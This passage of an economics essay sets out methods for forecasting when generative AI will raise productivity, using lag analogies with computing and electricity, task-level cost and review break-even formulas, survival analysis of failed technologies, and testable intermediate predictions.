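Forecasters should write down the start event, viability threshold, end event and impact measure before calculating any dates. The twelve dates in the table span 44 years, so a forecaster who tries several combinations first can find support for almost any view. Jovanovic and Rousseau's rule of starting each era when the technology reaches 1 percent diffusion in the median industry is a partial precedent.

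Forecasters already know how long computing took, though, and that knowledge could influence their choices even if they write them down. One person could sort AI's milestones into stages and another could sort computing's, using the same definitions and combining the dates only afterwards.

The drawback of fixing a start date is that an early mistake stays on the record, but a forecaster who finds a better date can publish the new result beside the old one. The wording of the survey question also needs to stay fixed, because a change can look like a surge in adoption, as it did in the Census Bureau's survey of firms in late 2025.

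### Match stages and show the judgement

Grubler, Wilson and Nemet argued for consistent comparisons between energy transitions, and Esposito and Zhang have applied the idea to AI. But matching stages between technologies requires judgement. No economic law establishes that GPT-2 is equivalent to the Apple II, for example, and a forecaster who expects slow change can choose matches that lead to a slow forecast.

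Written definitions don't fully solve the problem, because two reasonable definitions can give different dates. If a stage means "the first version that anyone paid for", the commercial computers of 1951 match GPT-3 in 2020, which gives 2064. If it means "the first version that ordinary people could easily get and use", the computers of 1977 arguably match ChatGPT, which gives 2040.

Some choices of analogy affect the forecast much more than others. Matching the computers of 1977 with GPT-3 instead of GPT-2 moves it only from 2037 to 2038, although that choice matters a great deal when comparing AI's spread with the internet's. Matching AlexNet with the transistor instead of the microprocessor moves the forecast from 2036 to 2060, so forecasters should spend their effort on this choice, ideally by asking several people to make it separately and publishing how far they disagree. If they disagree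 by decades, the analogy is too loose to support a forecast date.

Matching stages across technologies also means discarding some evidence. If a technology has no clear counterpart for a stage, as with electricity's mass standard, it's better to leave the cell empty than to invent a counterpart.

### Report three intervals

A lag has three intervals: invention to viability, viability to wide use, and wide use to a measured effect. For computers on office desks, these took about 30, 16 and 2 years. For generative AI at work, the first took five years if it runs from the transformer to ChatGPT, and the second took under four if use by 45 percent of workers counts as wide use. The third is censored, meaning that its end has not yet been observed. Applying computing's whole 48-year lag to AI would include 30 years for the first interval, which AI finished in five on these dates.

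Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between invention, innovation and adoption, which is a precedent for separating the stages, though they don't give each one a length. However, the intervals can overlap. Electricity's productivity gains arrived at about the time that motors reached half of factory capacity, so estimating the last two intervals separately and adding them could overstate the total. Each interval also needs its own start and end dates, which gives forecasters more dates to disagree about.

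### Date viability task by task

In 2022 ChatGPT was already useful for some tasks and hopeless at others, so its release, though a convenient date, doesn't mark viability for every task. Threshold models of the reaper gave each farm its own viability date. The equivalent for AI is a separate date for each task, when producing acceptable output with AI, including checking and correcting it, becomes cheaper than the present method.

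Esposito and Zhang build this condition into their model. In their version, the time spent on review and the time saved have the same hourly wage, so AI is the cheaper method when:

cost of computing < hourly wage × (hours to do the task by hand − hours to check and correct AI's output)

For a one-hour task done by a worker paid $40 an hour, AI saves money only if the computing costs less than $30 when checking and correction take 15 minutes, or less than $4 when they take 54 minutes. If they take the full hour, AI saves no money even if the computing is free.

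Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question with OpenAI's o3 model. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents with a newer model. The cost falls about 75-fold a year when a model first reaches a given score, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye caution that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in the market.

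Estimates of how fast AI costs fall also differ between benchmarks. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites research in which the cost of solving mathematics problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one benchmark and 3.23-fold on another. If AI is ten times too expensive for a task, it would become viable in about nine months at the first rate and about two years at the second.

Those dates apply only if nobody has to check the output. In *GDPval* (2025), a test of AI models on realistic tasks from various occupations, an expert needed 109 minutes on average to review a piece of work, at a cost of $86. If a worker keeps asking the model until it produces something acceptable, the expected cost is:

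cost per acceptable result = (model cost + review cost) / chance that one attempt is acceptable

AI therefore breaks even when:

chance that one attempt is acceptable = (model cost + review cost) / cost of doing the task by hand

The break-even chance is the same if the worker tries the model only once and does the task by hand when it fails. This is useful because the first formula assumes every attempt has the same chance of success, but a model that has failed at a task may well fail again.

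The median freelance project in the Remote Labor Index, a test described by Scale Labs, is worth $200. A hypothetical model costs $20 per attempt at such a project at first, and gets 13 times cheaper each year.

| | Model cost | Review cost | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $20 | $86 | 53 percent |
| One year later | $1.54 | $86 | 44 percent |
| Two years later | $0.12 | $86 | 43 percent |
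| Two years later, with review twice as fast | $0.12 | $43 | 22 percent |

After the first year, cheaper computing hardly affects the viability date, which then depends on how often the model succeeds and how quickly someone can check its work. GDPval's figures probably understate AI's viability, because a worker who knows the job might check the work faster than a grader. GDPval also counts a success only when graders rate the model's work better than a human's, and many employers would accept work that doesn't meet that standard.

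Checking time doesn't always determine whether an AI method is viable. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews of payments in the American food-assistance programme. In places where both methods met the target for reducing errors, review without AI cost a median of 8.0 times as much as combining AI flags with ordinary checks if each flag took 2.5 minutes to check, and 4.2 times as much if each took ten minutes. A forecaster unsure of the checking time could still call the combined method viable in most of those places.

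Checking could also become more expensive. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a "verification cost disease", in which experts check faster but their wages rise even faster. If a check takes 45 minutes instead of 60 but the expert's wage rises from $60 to $100 an hour, the cost of the check rises from $60 to $75. This delays viability only if the checker's wage rises faster than the wage of whoever would otherwise do the task. If the same expert would otherwise do the task, doing it by hand becomes more expensive too.

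Even a careful calculation can leave out the harm from errors that reviewers miss. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI reviewers looked up fewer figures and missed more errors when told that only 3 percent of drafts were wrong, even when the prompt also warned them to treat such claims as unverified. The experiment didn't test people, but people may also check less carefully as AI gets more reliable.

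The same work shows why the "present method" needs updating. For extracting figures from company accounts, a cheap model plus an AI reviewer cost 2.2 times as much as a better model working alone, and neither let any errors through in 20 trials. By late 2026, a new AI system may have to beat an existing AI system to count as viable. In that case, comparing it with a human would date its viability too early.

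A date in an AI forecast should come with the share of the task it covers, because AI can often do only part of a task. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) models jobs in which AI can take over some or all of the visual work, such as examining images, while a person does the rest. If the visual work takes a tenth of someone's time, automating it perfectly saves at most a tenth of the labour.

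Firms also have to pay to connect AI to their records and procedures. Esposito and Zhang mention that the savings would have to cover any such fixed investment. Suppose the connection costs $50,000 and AI saves $20 per insurance claim. Over five years, at 10 percent interest, the savings are worth about $76,000 to a firm with 1,000 claims a year and $38,000 to one with 500. Only the larger firm should buy the AI, much as only the larger farms should have bought reapers.

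Epoch AI's tests of AI models on its own staff's work are among the best recent evidence about real tasks. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, reported in October that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements for a human employee. They count this as failure because Epoch would reject or send back such work from a person. For example, Fable included too much information when designing a chart in Epoch's style.

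This standard is right for dating when AI can do a task unattended, but too strict for dating when AI first saves money, because a draft that meets 65 percent of the requirements is still useful if someone can fix the rest quickly. Hong and colleagues don't report how long the fixes would take, which is what a forecaster most needs to know. Two dates for every task would be useful, one for when AI is viable with checking and one for when it is viable without it.

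One task has arguably passed the first date already. Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable basic chart on its first try, so Epoch dropped that task from the test and now partly automates it. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. An organisation that hires contractors for such work could therefore reach viability before one that uses its own staff.

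To get a date for a whole occupation, a forecaster could weight its tasks by the hours they take and report when AI becomes viable for 10 percent and for 50 percent of those hours. This would be expensive because somebody has to grade the work, time the corrections and repeat both for each generation of models.

### Give a grid of defensible dates

AI forecasters should calculate lags using several start and end dates, as Bento and Wilson did for energy technologies. A grid of the results shows readers whether a conclusion depends on one disputed date. The forecast should include only defensible pairs of dates, however. The dates 2026 and 2070 come from mismatched stages, so pairing them can demonstrate how widely the method's estimates can vary but should not be part of a forecast.

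The matched pairings used above give 2028 to 2037 for computing and 2044 to 2051 for electricity. These ranges leave out the Dartmouth pairing, which has already failed, and the two pairings based on what people could buy. Someone else might put those pairings back, and a reader can see exactly how the ranges change. The main drawback of the grid is that readers may treat its cells as equally likely, or its middle as the best guess. The number of cells near a date depends on how many similar start events the forecaster listed, so it doesn't measure probability.

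### Include failures and unfinished cases

A lag calculated only from successes answers the question "how long did it take, given that it happened?" Suppose three technologies raised productivity after 10, 20 and 40 years, two others haven't done so after 15 and 30 years, and users abandoned a sixth. The average for the successes is 23 years. The Kaplan–Meier method, which statisticians use for censored data, takes account of all six:

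- After 10 years, one of the six has succeeded, so the chance of still waiting is 5/6, or 83 percent.
- After 20 years, one of the four that researchers can still follow has succeeded, which lowers the chance to 5/6 × 3/4, or 63 percent.
- After 40 years, only the last success and the abandoned technology remain, so the chance falls to 31 percent.

The chance of success doesn't pass one half until year 40, if we count the abandoned technology as never succeeding and assume the unfinished ones are otherwise typical.

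Even some successes are missing from the usual comparison. Edquist and Henrekson thought only three earlier innovations could rival computing, and one was the internal combustion engine. They left it out because there was little research on it and it spread at about the same time as electricity.

Adding failed technologies requires a list of technologies that people once expected to transform the economy, preferably taken from forecasts made at the time. Compiling the list takes work, and it becomes less relevant as it gets longer. Edquist and Henrekson mention one list of general-purpose technologies so long that it devalued the word "revolutionary".

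Tests of AI can have the opposite bias. Epoch removed the chart task once a model could do it, so the remaining tasks are all ones AI had not yet mastered. Using them to estimate the share of Epoch's work that AI can do would give too low a figure.

### Keep reach, intensity and productivity apart

By mid-2026, 45 percent of American workers used generative AI, but it took up only 6 percent of work hours and saved about 2 percent. A forecast needs separate end events for the share of workers using AI, the share of hours spent using it, and the share of hours saved. Comin and Mestieri set a good precedent by separating when a technology arrives from how heavily people use it.

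Intensity is the hardest to measure. Epoch AI estimated that the text OpenAI's systems processed per user grew by up to 20-fold between late 2023 and late 2024, because total volume rose 50-fold while the number of users rose about threefold or a little less. Yet a Pew survey found little change between 2022 and 2024 in how often people said they used such systems. Both can be right if the systems' answers got longer. Hours of use are a better measure of intensity than the amount of text, but people have to report them from memory, and few surveys collect them.

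### Say what would change the forecast

An analogy implies intermediate dates as well as a final one. If AI followed computing's timetable from the IBM PC, 25 percent of workers would have used it in 2025 and 46 percent in 2034. The share of workers using AI had already passed 25 percent by 2024 and reached 45 percent in 2026. A forecaster who still expects the productivity surge in 2036 has to explain why productivity would follow computing's timetable when adoption hasn't. One possible explanation is that AI is used for a small share of work hours.

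That explanation can be tested. If the share of hours keeps growing at its recent rate, it will be about 11 percent at the end of 2028. The forecaster could commit to an earlier date if the share is above 15 percent by then, and a later one if it is below 8 percent. An average of several surveys would be safer than a single one, since the share fell by a percentage point in one survey in 2026.

The best tests separate rival explanations. Esposito and Zhang find that industries more exposed to AI had no unusual job losses through early 2026. Their model predicts this if AI's gains spread over about seven years, but the same result would appear if AI had no effect on jobs. A sudden gain would have cut paid hours by 4.6 percent, and no such drop occurred. Esposito and Zhang would look first at hiring of new workers in the most exposed occupations to tell gradual change from no change.

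Epoch AI's *how close is ai to taking my job* is a good example to follow when forecasting individual tasks. Anson Ho, a researcher there, gave a 10 percent chance that AI could move an article from Google Docs to Epoch's website and newsletter by the end of 2026, and a 50 percent chance by mid-2028. AI succeeds only if he would want to use the result in practice. His standard is personal, so another researcher might judge the same output differently.

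Forecasts of national productivity will take much longer to check. Five years after the acceleration in productivity from computing began, most academic economists still thought it was too early to say whether it would last. On that precedent, nobody could fairly judge a forecast for 2036 until the early 2040s.
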